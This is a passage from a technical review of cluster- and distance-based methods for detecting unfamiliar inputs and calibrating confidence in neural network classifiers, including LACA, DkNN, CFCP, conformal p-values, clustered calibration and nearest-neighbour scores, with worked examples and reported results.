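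The gap for unfamiliar images was 0.343 on Imagewoof but only 0.181 on Imagenette. A likely reason is that one of Imagenette's ten classes is a dog breed, the English springer spaniel, so beagles and golden retrievers are not entirely unlike the images the Imagenette network was trained on.

The experiments do not establish why DkNN failed, but its scores contain a clue. A mean of 0.901 on familiar images is suspiciously high for a p-value, since ties should be rare when the counts add up neighbours from eleven layers on a problem this hard. Suppose the neighbours' labels had nothing to do with the image. Each of the ten classes would then get a p-value spread evenly between 0 and 1, and DkNN would report the largest of the ten. The largest of ten independent numbers of this kind averages

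$$\frac{10}{11} \approx 0.91$$

DkNN's five means on Imagewoof all lie between 0.901 and 0.924. The neighbours it found on this network may have been little better than randomly chosen training images.

Several things could cause this. Most of the eleven layers probably mix the breeds thoroughly, and DkNN gives those layers as much weight as the few late ones that separate the breeds. The activation vectors are also very long (262,144 numbers at the first layer of a standard network of this type), so an approximate search may return poor neighbours. The set-up may also contain an error. The accuracy of DkNN's own predictions would help to check these explanations, since random neighbours would give about 10%, but Lehmann reports only the networks' accuracy.

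He also did not try dropping the early layers here, although doing so had improved DkNN's gap on CIFAR-10 from 0.293 to 0.384. So the result shows that DkNN fails with these eleven layers and these settings. Using only the last few layers might have fixed it, and LACA's layer weights may explain much of LACA's success. Testing DkNN with the same weights would have shown how much the clusters contributed.

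### Missing comparisons

Lehmann compared LACA only with DkNN, which is not a demanding standard. In the tests by Kroeger and Bindschaedler, DkNN's AUROC was slightly lower than that of softmax confidence on two of three networks (0.83 against 0.85 for a network that sorts portraits by hair colour, and 0.95 against 0.96 for house numbers). On CIFAR-10 it was higher, at 0.79 against 0.72. But with a threshold that let 95% of familiar images pass, DkNN also passed 84% of unfamiliar ones, compared with 72% for softmax confidence. A method that only matches DkNN could easily be worse than softmax confidence, which the network already provides and which Lehmann could have included in the tables with almost no extra work.

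The tests also don't show whether LACA's score is lower for wrong predictions than for right ones. The Imagewoof network misclassified about 800 of its 3,179 familiar test images, which was enough to make the comparison. Without it, there is no evidence either way on whether a user should trust a prediction more because its LACA score is high.

No independent group appears to have published a replication of LACA, and no work from 2024 to 2026 appears to have used it. The closest thing to an outside test comes from two similar methods.

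The first is MACS, by Capelli and colleagues, who do not cite LACA. Like LACA, it compresses each layer's activations, sorts them into clusters and records which classes each cluster contains. For a new image, it uses these records to estimate the probability of every class at every layer. It then compares these estimates with the typical ones for the class that the network predicted. MACS therefore scores the prediction, whereas LACA scores the input. Capelli and colleagues tested MACS on VGG16, a convolutional network, and ViT-B/16, which uses the newer transformer design, both trained on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. The table gives the AUROC of MACS first and that of softmax confidence second.

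| Test | VGG16 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar: photographs of places | 0.85 / 0.84 | 0.88 / 0.84 |
| Unfamiliar: house numbers | 0.81 / 0.82 | 0.90 / 0.90 |
| Attacked with BIM | 0.78 / 0.51 | 0.85 / 0.56 |
| Attacked with PGD | 0.79 / 0.50 | 0.87 / 0.55 |
| Wrong predictions on familiar images | 0.83 / 0.87 | 0.87 / 0.90 |

On unfamiliar images, cluster records added little to softmax confidence, and they were worse than softmax confidence at finding wrong predictions. They helped a lot against BIM and PGD, which push the network into confident mistakes that softmax confidence can't reveal. Against two other attacks, which stop as soon as the wrong class is barely ahead, softmax confidence did about as well or better. If LACA behaves the same way, its main use would be against attacks like BIM and PGD, at least until attackers start targeting the clusters.

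The second related method is Kroeger and Bindschaedler's cluster paths. It records which cluster an image falls into at each layer and flags the image if few training images took the same path. It doesn't use class labels. Its AUROC was 0.97 on all three networks, and when it accepted 95% of familiar images, it accepted only 6% to 7% of unfamiliar ones. These results are far better than DkNN's, but they don't carry over to LACA. Cluster paths describes each layer's activations by six summary numbers, such as the mean and the maximum, and checks at every layer whether these numbers are unusual for the cluster. LACA has no such check and always assigns an image to the nearest cluster, however far away it is. Kroeger and Bindschaedler also helped themselves choose the number of clusters by using random pictures from a collection that supplied one of their seven test sets, which may have made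 that test somewhat easier.

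## Can cluster records give a guarantee about predictions?

LACA's score has no error rate, so nobody can say in advance how many ordinary images an alarm threshold of 0.05 would flag. Ranking the score among the scores of other ordinary images, as DkNN does, would provide an error rate. CFCP uses cluster records to produce sets of labels that contain the correct label at a chosen rate. In both cases the guarantee comes from the ranking and holds on average over inputs.

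### A p-value for LACA

The ranking needs a second held-out set of $n$ ordinary images $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the ranking set. Low LACA scores are the suspicious ones, so the p-value of a new image is the share of images that score as low or lower, counting the new image itself:

$$p(x) = \frac{1 + |\{i : s(x_i) \leq s(x)\}|}{n + 1}$$

If the new image scores 0.30 and 9 of 499 ranking images score 0.30 or less, its p-value is (9 + 1)/(499 + 1), or 0.02. An alarm set at a p-value of 0.05 flags at most 5% of ordinary images on average. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) describes the general method, which fixes the scoring rule on separate data before the ranking starts.

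The 750 calibration images that Lehmann used can't also serve as the ranking set, because they supplied the shares from which LACA computes its scores. Each of them raised the share of the cluster it fell into. If a class has 75 calibration images and a cluster receives 1% of that class in the long run, there is a 47% chance that none of the 75 lands there. A new image of the class that lands there would then have a share of 0, which no calibration image can have for its own class. New ordinary images would therefore look stranger than they are when ranked among the calibration images, and the alarm would tend to go off too often.

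One could split the 750 images in half. The shares would then rest on about 37 images per class, which makes them rougher. The false-alarm rate would also be less certain, because the 5% is an average over possible ranking sets. Vovk shows that, for a target rate of $\epsilon$, the actual rate exceeds

$$\epsilon + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

with a probability of at most $\delta$. With 375 ranking images, a target of 5% and $\delta = 0.05$, this comes to 11.3%. Vovk calls the formula somewhat crude, and his exact version gives about 7%.

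LACA's many zero scores are a bigger problem. If 40 of 499 ranking images score 0, every new image with a score of 0 gets a p-value of 41/500, or 0.082. An alarm at 0.05 would then never go off, even for an image whose clusters have no class in common. This could easily happen on harder data, since the mean score of ordinary CIFAR-10 images was only 0.358 at $t = 0.1$. Breaking ties at random would restore alarms for some zero-scoring images, but those images would be selected by chance.

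The ranking also leaves the order of the images unchanged, so it controls false alarms without making LACA better at telling familiar images from unfamiliar ones. It could, however, correct the unequal treatment of classes. Vovk describes p-values that compare an example only with others of the same class. For LACA, this means ranking $s(x,c)$ among the ranking images of class $c$, so that a class with several visual types is no longer penalized for being spread over several clusters. Each class then gets its own p-value, and the classes with p-values above 0.1 form a prediction set, a list of labels that contains the true one at least 90% of the time.

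### How a threshold turns probabilities into sets

Lavi and colleagues' CFCP also produces prediction sets, but it starts from the fraction of a cluster's members that belong to each class, whereas LACA uses the fraction of a class's members that fall in each cluster. The standard procedure for producing prediction sets, split conformal prediction, works with any classifier that gives probabilities.

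Let $q_x(y)$ be the probability of label $y$ for input $x$. In the simplest version, called LAC, the nonconformity score is $1 - q_x(y)$. One computes it for $n$ held-out examples with their true labels, sorts the results, and takes the one in position

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

as the threshold, where $\alpha$ is the tolerated error rate. With 99 examples and $\alpha = 0.1$, this is the 90th smallest score. If it is 0.85, the prediction set of a new input contains every label with a probability of at least 0.15. An input with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 gets a set of two labels.

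The score of a new example from the same source is at or below the threshold at least 90% of the time, by the same ranking argument as for p-values. Poor probabilities lead to large sets, but the sets still contain the true label at least 90% of the time, because the argument does not depend on the quality of the probabilities.

Lavi and colleagues use three other rules. APS adds up the probabilities from the most likely label downwards until the total reaches a threshold. RAPS adds a penalty for labels far down the list. SAPS mostly ignores the probabilities below the top one and uses the labels' ranks instead.

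### How CFCP builds its probabilities

CFCP keeps the threshold procedure but changes the input probabilities $q_x$. It takes the activations of a single late layer, the embedding, and scales each vector to length 1. Spherical k-means, which measures closeness by the angle between vectors, then divides the training examples into $K$ clusters. CFCP doesn't use PCA or UMAP, so it avoids LACA's search for neighbours when a new image arrives.

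An input belongs partly to each of its $m$ nearest clusters. If $\delta_j$ is the cosine of the angle between the input and the $j$-th nearest centre, the weight of that cluster is

$$w_j = \frac{\exp(\delta_j/\tau)}{\sum_{i=1}^{m} \exp(\delta_i/\tau)}$$

where a smaller $\tau$ concentrates the weight on the nearest centre. For cosines of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 and $\tau = 0.1$, the weights are 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04.

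Next, CFCP uses these weights to distribute each example from one part of the calibration data over its nearest clusters, and adds up the labels in each cluster. It turns the counts into smoothed shares $\hat p_h(c)$ with the same formula that could remove LACA's zeros. The formula adds $\beta$ imaginary examples with the same mix of classes as the whole data set. Suppose a cluster has 20 examples, 18 of them horses, in a data set with 100 equally common classes. The raw share is 0.90. With $\beta = 10$, the smoothed share is (18 + 10 × 0.01)/(20 + 10), or 0.60. If the cluster had 900 horses among 1,000 examples, the smoothed share would be 0.89, so the correction matters mainly for small clusters.

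The local estimate for an input is the weighted average over its clusters:

$$q_x^{\text{local}}(c) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} w_j\,\hat p_{h_j}(c)$$

If the other two clusters have horse shares of 0.30 and 0.05, the result is 0.51.

CFCP does not rely on this number alone. It mixes in the network's own probability $\pi_x(c)$, and the mixture depends on how concentrated the weights are and how many examples the nearby clusters hold:

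$$r = \left(\max_j w_j\right)^{\gamma} \cdot \frac{\bar S}{\bar S + \beta_{\text{sup}}}, \qquad q_x(c) = \pi_x(c) + r\left[q_x^{\text{local}}(c) - \pi_x(c)\right]$$

$\bar S$ is the weighted average size of the nearby clusters. If they hold 20, 30 and 40 examples, $\bar S$ is 23.3. With $\gamma = 1$ and $\beta_{\text{sup}} = 40$, $r$ is 0.71 × 0.37, or 0.26. If the network gives "horse" a probability of 0.80, the final probability is 0.80 + 0.26 × (0.51 − 0.80), or 0.72.

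The clusters may have even less influence in practice. On CIFAR-100, CFCP filled its cluster records from 6,000 examples. Most of the best settings that Lavi and colleagues list for this data use 120 clusters, which gives an average of 50 examples per cluster. About half of the listed settings have a $\beta_{\text{sup}}$ of 150, so $r$ could not exceed 50/200, or 0.25, for a cluster of average size. At least three quarters of the probability would then come directly from the network.

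The conformal threshold is set last, and it must be set on examples that were not used to build the cluster records. Lavi and colleagues prove that the prediction sets then contain the true label with probability at least $1 - \alpha$. They treat every step before the threshold as a fixed scoring rule, so the proof would also hold for clusters drawn at random.

### Results on images and text

The clusters can still affect which inputs the sets fail to cover and how large the sets are. Lavi and colleagues measured this on three classifiers with many classes. The first sorted the small photographs of CIFAR-100 with 60% accuracy. The second sorted ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes with 78% accuracy, and they also tested it on ImageNet-V2, a later collection for the same classes. The third assigned abstracts from Web of Science, a database of research papers, to 134 fields with 88% accuracy.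 The team aimed for 90% coverage and averaged the results over five random splits of the data.

The experiments compared CFCP with five alternatives under each of the four rules. Split is the standard procedure, using the network's own probabilities. ICP sets a separate threshold for each class, and CCP shares thresholds between classes with similar scores. NCP gives more weight to held-out examples near the input. RC3P also works class by class and accounts for the label's rank.

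Their main measure is class coverage, the share of classes whose test examples were covered at least 90% of the time. The table lists class coverage, then the average number of labels per set, for two of the four rules.

| Data | Rule | CFCP | Split | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | LAC | 0.592 / 7.9 | 0.516 / 8.0 | 0.568 / 11.2 (ICP, RC3P) |
| CIFAR-100 | APS | 0.590 / 8.3 | 0.516 / 11.1 | 0.582 / 11.3 (RC3P) |
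| ImageNet | LAC | 0.508 / 1.9 | 0.499 / 1.8 | 0.494 / 1.9 (NCP) |
| ImageNet | APS | 0.672 / 15.1 | 0.655 / 35.2 | 0.667 / 15.2 (NCP) |
| ImageNet-V2 | LAC | 0.446 / 2.5 | 0.452 / 2.4 | 0.445 / 2.8 (NCP) |
| ImageNet-V2 | APS | 0.714 / 31.2 | 0.710 / 64.7 | 0.712 / 28.1 (RC3P) |
| Web of Science | LAC | 0.645 / 2.5 | 0.622 / 1.2 | 0.634 / 3.8 (RC3P) |
| Web of Science | APS | 0.633 / 1.5 | 0.546 / 3.4 | 0.609 / 1.5 (NCP) |

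CFCP had the highest class coverage in 15 of the 16 comparisons. The exception was ImageNet-V2 with LAC, where Split had higher coverage. The guarantee doesn't apply to any of the methods on ImageNet-V2 because the threshold came from the original ImageNet. CFCP's prediction sets were smaller than those of the strongest competitor in 10 of the 16 comparisons.

Most of the leads are small. CFCP's 95% confidence interval lies entirely above those of all five alternatives only for ImageNet with RAPS, though overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference. The four rules share the same networks and data, so the 16 comparisons aren't independent. If they were, 15 wins would be unlikely by luck.

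A bigger concern is that a class can fail the class coverage measure by chance. Each CIFAR-100 class had 25 test images per split, so it counted as covered only if the prediction sets included the correct label for at least 23 of them. If every class had a true coverage of exactly 90%, only 54% of the classes would pass on average. For ImageNet, with 50 test images per class, 62% would pass, and for ImageNet-V2, with 10, 74% would. A class coverage of 0.59 on CIFAR-100 therefore does not show that the other 41% of classes have true coverage below 90%.

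A method can also score well by treating classes unevenly. Suppose its sets always cover 80 of 100 classes and cover the other 20 only half the time. Overall coverage is then 90% and class coverage is 80%, far above the 54% for perfectly even treatment. A method can also raise class coverage by covering more than 90% of inputs overall. The result tables don't list overall coverage, so it is hard to tell how much each effect contributes.

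Other measures that Lavi and colleagues report show signs of uneven coverage across classes. On Web of Science with APS, CFCP's prediction sets contained the right label only about 6% of the time for its worst-covered class, compared with 62% for the worst-covered class when each class had a separate threshold. The average shortfall below 90%, weighted by how common each class is, was 0.038 for CFCP and 0.020 for separate thresholds. Some classes are rare, which makes the worst-class figures noisy, but all methods were tested on the same classes.

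On CIFAR-100, CFCP covered some classes less often than others, even though all classes are equally common. With APS, it covered turtles 74% of the time and possums 78%, compared with 82% and 86% for NCP. But NCP's sets for these classes were much larger, with about 20 labels instead of 12 or 13. The comparison also favours NCP somewhat, because Lavi and colleagues picked out the classes on which CFCP did worst. They attribute the low coverage to averaging over nearby clusters and using a single threshold for all inputs, both of which can let more typical classes outweigh an unusual one.

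### How much the clusters contributed

Lavi and colleagues also tested two reduced versions of CFCP on ImageNet. The full version used 180 clusters and spread each image over the nearest 50. One reduced version assigned each image to its nearest cluster only, and the other put all images into a single cluster. With APS, the average set had 15 labels in the full version, 30 in the nearest-cluster version and 340 in the single-cluster version. With LAC, the averages were 2.1, 15.5 and 340, but the full version had the most classes below 90% coverage (454, compared with 431 and 397).

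They conclude that learned clusters and partial membership together produce the gains. But the formula for $r$ suggests another reason for the large sets. When an image belongs to just one cluster, its largest weight is 1, which raises $r$ and reduces the influence of the network's own probabilities. With a single cluster for all the data, the cluster is also very large, so $r$ is close to 1 unless $\beta_{\text{sup}}$ is very large too. That version's predictions hardly depend on the image. Discarding most of the classifier might be expected to give sets as large as its 340 labels, so that result is weak evidence about the clusters.

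Setting $r$ to 0 is a cleaner way to remove the clusters, and it gives exactly Split. Compared with Split, the clusters raised class coverage on CIFAR-100 with LAC from 0.516 to 0.592 at the same set size, but on ImageNet only from 0.499 to 0.508. They had a larger effect on ImageNet with APS, where the sets shrank from 35 labels to 15. Split needed only 1.8 labels with LAC, so the network probably gave small probabilities to many labels, which APS has to add up. Sharpening those probabilities with a single correction for all images might have achieved much of the same reduction in set size. Lavi and colleagues did not try this with Split, but they used a single correction for NCP, whose sets were about as small as CFCP's.

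CFCP's six settings also need tuning for each data set. Lavi and colleagues write that near-best settings typically differ by only one or two percentage points in class coverage. In their example, CIFAR-100 with APS, class coverage under the best settings ranged from 53.2% to 56.6%, with 7.5 to 12 labels per set. CFCP beat the best other method by only 0.8 points on this data and rule, so the choice of settings can matter more than the choice of method.

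### Coverage on average and coverage for each input

A guarantee of 90% on average can hold even when predictions are wrong far more often for some groups than for others. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who predicts how far a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. The predictions could be right for 95% of all patients and still always be wrong for patients under 25, if they are right often enough for older patients. A patient would prefer a guarantee that holds for people with exactly the same age, history and symptoms, which is called conditional coverage.

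No useful method can guarantee coverage for each individual input without assumptions about the data. Vovk proves this for classification by adapting a lemma of Lei and Wasserman. If a photograph has never occurred before, we can't be certain from the data how labels behave at exactly that point. The right label in a tiny region around it might be "teapot". A method that guarantees 90% coverage for every input and every possible source of data must allow for that case, so its prediction set must include "teapot" at least 90% of the time. The same is true of every other label.

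The sets must therefore contain at least 90% of all labels on average, or 900 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Including each label at random with a probability of 0.9 would match that without using the photograph. The only exception is an input that keeps recurring exactly, because its own past labels can then be used. Exact repeats are realistic for a form with three yes-or-no questions but not for photographs.

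Barber and colleagues consider a weaker guarantee of 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of the population. A simple way to meet it is to require 99.5% coverage overall. Misses are then at most 0.5% of all cases, so even if they all fell into one group of 10%, they would make up only 5% of that group. However, the prediction sets have to be very large. For predictions of a numerical quantity, Barber and colleagues prove that no method without assumptions can do essentially better. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) lists similar impossibility results for estimates of a conditional mean or median.

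One way around these results is to make assumptions. Lavi and colleagues prove that CFCP with a randomised form of APS achieves the target coverage in every region of inputs if $q_x$ equals the true probability of each label. This is a strong assumption, since anyone who knew the true probabilities could build good sets without calibration data. They also give an approximate version, in which coverage in a region falls short of the target by at most the largest gap between the distribution of scores in that region and the overall distribution. If the gap is 0.05, an ideal 90% threshold computed from unlimited data still gives at least 85% coverage there. But CFCP doesn't measure the gap, so a user can't tell which regions have low coverage.

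The other way to get a guarantee is to specify the groups in advance. The proof by Barber and colleagues relies on allowing any group, including one containing only the inputs that a method gets wrong. They also show that useful guarantees are possible for a restricted family of groups, such as patients similar to a given one, but become harder to achieve as the family grows more complex.

### Separate thresholds for fixed clusters

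Clusters fit this description well. Once k-means has run on the training data, the clusters are fixed, and every new input falls into exactly one of them. Vovk's method for categories then applies directly. If $s(x,y)$ measures how well label $y$ fits input $x$, and $h(x)$ is the input's cluster, the p-value compares the input only with held-out examples from the same cluster:

$$p^y(x) = \frac{1 + |\{i : h(x_i) = h(x),\ s(x_i,y_i) \leq s(x,y)\}|}{1 + |\{i : h(x_i) = h(x)\}|}$$

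Within each cluster, not just across all inputs, the set of labels with a p-value above 0.1 contains the true label with at least 90% probability.

This requires more data. In a cluster with $n$ held-out examples, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(n+1)$. With 8 examples, that is 0.11, which is too high to exclude any label at 90% coverage, so every set contains all the classes. To exclude a label, a cluster needs at least 9 examples at 90% coverage, 19 at 95%, and 99 at 99%.

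Nine held-out examples are enough to guarantee 90% coverage on average over possible held-out sets, but the threshold is then the worst of the nine scores, which makes it unreliable. If no scores are tied, the cluster's actual coverage is below 80% whenever all nine examples fall within the best-fitting 80% of the cluster's examples, which has a probability of $0.8^9$, or 13%. With 99 examples, the actual coverage would usually be within about three percentage points of 90%.

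A method like CFCP might use one threshold for all clusters because some clusters can have too few examples to set their own. On CIFAR-100, CFCP had 1,500 examples left to set thresholds. That is an average of 12.5 for each of the 120 clusters, and some would have fewer than 9. On ImageNet, it had about 20,000 examples for 180 clusters, or about 111 each, so separate thresholds would have been possible. Lavi and colleagues suggest thresholds that depend on the class or cluster as future work, and they claim no exact guarantee for individual clusters with the current CFCP.

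LACA would reach this limit sooner because it uses clusters at several layers. Its SVHN network had up to 4,200 combinations of clusters. Setting a separate threshold for each would take at least 37,800 held-out images, even if they were spread evenly, and Lehmann had 750. That would be enough to set thresholds for the clusters of a single layer, with about 75 images for each of ten clusters.

A guarantee for a cluster still holds only on average over its inputs. If a cluster is 95% horses and 5% donkeys, the prediction sets could omit the correct label for every donkey and still reach 90% coverage. Vovk's categories can combine cluster and class, which would prevent this, but ten clusters and ten classes make 100 categories. With 750 images, each category would have 7.5 on average, which is below the minimum.

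### Correcting probabilities cluster by cluster

Some users want one answer with an accurate probability instead of a set of labels. *Clustered Calibration* (Lavi, Shapira and Rappoport, 2025), written by the same team a few months before CFCP, uses clusters for this purpose. It starts from the observation that a classifier may be overconfident about some kinds of input and not others.

The usual remedy for overconfidence is a single correction for all inputs. Temperature scaling, for example, divides the raw class scores by a number $T$. If two classes have raw scores of 2 and 0, the confidence is 88%, and with $T = 2$ it drops to 73%. Clustered Calibration fits a separate correction for each cluster $h$ by minimising

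$$\sum_i w_h(x_i)\,\ell_i(\theta_h) + \lambda\,\lVert\theta_h - \theta_0\rVert^2$$

where $w_h(x_i)$ is the degree to which example $i$ belongs to the cluster. The loss $\ell_i$ is the negative logarithm of the corrected probability of the true label, so it is large when the classifier was confident and wrong. The second term pulls the cluster's settings $\theta_h$ towards those of the single correction, $\theta_0$, which protects small clusters from overfitting. A new input gets a weighted average of the corrected probabilities. If it belongs 75% to a cluster with $T = 1$ and 25% to one with $T = 2$, its confidence in the example is 84%.

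The method worked most consistently on tabular data with decision trees as the classifiers. On a data set about strokes, it found four groups of patients. In one group, mostly aged 60 to 78, 14.9% had had a stroke, while in another, mostly aged 13 to 29, almost nobody had. Across six such data sets and six classifier sizes, the clustered correction had a lower average loss than the best single correction in all 36 cases, but the typical improvement was only 0.24%. Lavi and colleagues had nine clustered variants to choose from and only three single ones, which may explain part of the gap.

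The results for neural networks were mixed. The table shows the average loss, where lower is better. The clustered column uses the same type of correction as the column before it. The last column bases its corrections on the network's confidence instead of clusters.

| Data | Uncorrected | Single correction | Clustered | Best by confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 2.337 | 1.626 | 1.616 | 1.649 |
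| ImageNet | 1.478 | 0.878 | 0.878 | 0.869 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.503 | 0.328 | 0.324 | 0.300 |
| Emotions in short texts | 0.167 | 0.158 | 0.157 | 0.152 |

Correcting the probabilities without clusters gave nearly all of the improvement, and adding clusters helped little. With temperature scaling on CIFAR-100, clusters raised the loss from 1.642 to 1.679. On text, sorting predictions by confidence worked better than clustering. Lavi and colleagues found that the clusters of film reviews were geometrically neat but that the classifier was about equally overconfident in all of them, so correcting each cluster separately could add little. This is further evidence against choosing clusters by silhouette score alone, as LACA does.

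A common measure of calibration can get worse even when clusters improve the predictions. Suppose half of the inputs have a positive label 70% of the time and the other half 30% of the time. Predicting 50% for every input is perfectly calibrated, since half of all labels are positive. Predicting 60% for the first group and 40% for the second is closer to the true rate in both groups, and it lowers the average log loss from 0.693 to 0.632. But the usual calibration error, which groups predictions by their stated probability, rises from 0 to 0.1.

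Clustered Calibration has no counterpart to the conformal guarantee. Lavi and colleagues prove only that, with unlimited data, the best possible correction that uses cluster information is at least as good as the best one that doesn't. Even with perfect probabilities, someone would still have to decide which predictions to hand to a person. Das, Dasgupta and Dutta (2025), in *Geometric Calibration and Neutral Zones for Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Class Classification*, measured the two steps separately on a classifier for viruses used in gene therapy. Correcting the probabilities raised accuracy only from 83.2% to 83.5%. Sending the least certain 34.5% of cases to a person, without using clusters, cut the error rate among the rest from 16.8% to 6.9%.

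## Does clustering do better than simpler measures of distance?

LACA's clearest advantage over DkNN is speed, but a method can also save time by measuring distance in a single late layer, without clustering. Tests of this approach suggest that the number of clusters matters little at late layers, and that distance contains information that class records omit.

### One cluster or many

Sehwag, Chiang and Mittal (2021), in *SSD*, trained networks without class labels. Their contrastive training makes a network produce similar activations for two altered copies of the same image and different activations for different images. K-means then divides the training images' activations at one layer into clusters, and a new image with activations $z_x$ gets the outlier score

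$$s(x) = \min_h\, v_h^{\top}\,\Sigma_h^{-1}\,v_h, \qquad v_h = z_x - \mu_h$$

where $\mu_h$ is the centre of cluster $h$ and $\Sigma_h$ describes how far the cluster extends in each direction. This is the square of the Mahalanobis distance, which measures a deviation relative to the usual spread in that direction. If a cluster has a standard deviation of 10 along one axis and 1 along the other, a point 10 units out along the first axis scores 1, and a point 5 units out along the second scores 25.

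Sehwag and colleagues varied the number of clusters, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar images and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar ones. Their network has four blocks of layers. More clusters raised the AUROC at the end of each of the first three blocks but lowered it at the end of the fourth. Detection was best at the fourth block, so they used that block for their other tests and treated all training images as one cluster. The AUROC was then 0.906 for CIFAR-100 photographs and 0.996 for house numbers.

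A single centre can work because the Mahalanobis distance gives heavy weight to directions in which familiar images hardly vary. When Sehwag and colleagues examined the directions one at a time, those with the most variation separated the two collections least. LACA keeps only the 50 directions with the most variation at each layer, so it may discard some of the most useful ones.

The success of a single cluster is not direct evidence against LACA. LACA works on classifiers trained with labels, and Sehwag and colleagues found that more clusters helped for their own classifiers of that kind. More clusters also helped at early layers, which LACA uses. But LACA chooses the number of clusters by silhouette score, which often gives few clusters at those layers and does not necessarily give the number that works best for detection.

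Distance can also fail badly when the unfamiliar images are similar to the familiar ones. When an ordinary CIFAR-100 classifier was tested with CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar images, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.553, barely better than guessing, while softmax confidence reached 0.780. Using labels in the contrastive training raised the distance's AUROC to about 0.72, but softmax probabilities from a small classifier on the same activations still did better, at 0.783.

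Sinhamahapatra, Koner and colleagues (2022), in *Is it all a cluster game?*, varied both the training and the clusters. They trained 50-layer networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 using ordinary training, contrastive training, or a contrastive method that uses labels to pull images of the same class together. At the last hidden layer, they used one cluster for all images, one per class, or clusters found by k-means or a related method that allows stretched clusters. They measured distance by the angle between vectors or by the Mahalanobis formula.

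On CIFAR-10, using ten k-means clusters detected unfamiliar images about as well as using the ten classes, and adding more clusters changed little. In the network trained with labels and contrast, about 90% of the images in a typical cluster came from one class, so the clusters mostly matched the labels. The network trained without labels did best with a single cluster and the Mahalanobis distance in nearly every case, which agrees with SSD. On CIFAR-100, ordinary training with one cluster per class and the angle worked best. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues concluded that there was "no clear winner".

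They also expected each cluster to need its own threshold, because the largest was almost 2.5 times as wide as the smallest. To test this, they ranked an image's distance among the distances of other images in the same cluster. Ranking it among the distances of all images did slightly better in most cases, perhaps because the clusters overlap.

So at a late layer, an engineer who has class labels can take one centre per class and skip the search for clusters.

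### Distance to a class centre in the softmax output

The simplest place to measure distance is the classifier's output. Sikar, Garcez and colleagues (2024), in *When to Accept Automated Predictions and When to Defer to Human Judgment?*, treat the ten softmax probabilities of an image as a point $p(x)$. The centre $m_c$ of class $c$ is the average of these points over the training images that the network correctly assigned to $c$. An image with predicted class $\hat y$ then has the distance

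$$d(x) = \lVert p(x) - m_{\hat y} \rVert$$

Each class also has a safety threshold, the smallest distance between its centre and any misclassified training image. Sikar and colleagues expect every prediction below the threshold to be correct and would send the rest to a person. On MNIST, the thresholds lay between 0.685 and 0.725, and only 4 of 9,838 correct test predictions fell at or above them.

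This result is much weaker than it looks. For each digit, the counts of correct and wrong predictions add up to the number of images of that digit, so the distances for wrong predictions apparently run to the centre of the true class. A wrong prediction gives the true class a probability of at most 50%. If the centre is the corner where the true class has a probability of 1, the distance can't be smaller than

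$$\sqrt{0.5^2 + 0.5^2} \approx 0.71$$

whatever the network has learned. Thresholds near 0.7 therefore follow from geometry. In use, only the predicted class is known, and an image that the network gets wrong with 99% confidence lies very close to that class's centre.

Sikar, d'Avila Garcez and Weyde (2025), in *Explorations of the Softmax Space*, measured the distance to the predicted class's centre and tried a range of thresholds. At a threshold of 0.8, the digit classifier had 64 correct predictions for every wrong one. At 0.05, it had 632, but the threshold also rejected about 8% of the correct predictions. They then gave the same network handwritten letters and CIFAR-10 photographs converted to the format of the digits. The table shows the percentage of images that passed.

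| Threshold | Digits | Letters | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 99.9 | 97.4 | 85.5 |
| 0.3 | 97.2 | 67.2 | 27.2 |
| 0.1 | 93.9 | 47.0 | 6.9 |
| 0.05 | 91.8 | 38.7 | 3.0 |

A threshold near the original safety level is useless here because it accepts most of the photographs. A strict threshold works well on photographs but still accepts more than a third of the letters, some of which look like digits.

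The distance is also nearly the same as softmax confidence. The centres lie close to the corners, with any two centres 1.37 to 1.40 apart, compared with 1.41 for the corners. With ten classes, if the predicted class has a probability of $1 - \varepsilon$, the output's distance from that class's corner is between $1.05\,\varepsilon$ and $1.41\,\varepsilon$, depending on how the remaining probability is divided. The score can therefore add little to the confidence the network already reports. If softmax gives high confidence to the prediction that an orange is an apple, the score will also rate that prediction as highly credible.

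### Neighbours in a late layer

Mandelbaum and Weinshall (2017), in *Distance-based Confidence Score for Neural Network Classifiers*, used the layer just before the output. For a new image, they find the $k$ nearest training images, at distances $d_j$ and with labels $y_j$, and compute

$$D(x) = \frac{\sum_{j:\,y_j = \hat y} e^{-d_j}}{\sum_{j} e^{-d_j}}$$

If the three nearest images are at distances 1, 2 and 2, and the first two have the predicted label, the score is (0.37 + 0.14)/(0.37 + 0.14 + 0.14), or about 0.79.

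Mandelbaum and Weinshall describe this as a measure of local density, but the score would still be 0.79 if the distances were 101, 102 and 102. Like softmax, the formula depends only on the gaps between its inputs, so an image far from the training data can score as high as a typical one. The score is better suited to judging whether a label is right. The table gives the AUROC of this score, and then of entropy, for separating correct from wrong predictions. Entropy measures how evenly the softmax output spreads its probability.

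| Training | CIFAR-100 | STL-10 (ten kinds of object) | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.789 / 0.833 | 0.798 / 0.806 | 0.916 / 0.916 |
| With a distance penalty | 0.853 / 0.837 | 0.824 / 0.786 | 0.925 / 0.907 |
| With adversarial examples | 0.843 / 0.851 | 0.863 / 0.816 | 0.925 / 0.918 |

On ordinary networks, nearest-neighbour scores did no better than entropy. They usually helped when the network had been trained to arrange its activations suitably, for example with a penalty that pulls images of the same class together and pushes other classes apart. Needing such training removes one of the attractions of these scores, which is that an engineer can add them to a finished classifier. Storage was less of a problem, since Mandelbaum and Weinshall could store just 5% of the training data without affecting the results.

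Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, dropped the labels and kept the distance. They scale each activation vector of the same late layer to length 1 and use the distance to the $k$-th nearest training vector:

$$r_k(x) = \lVert z_x - z_{(k)} \rVert$$

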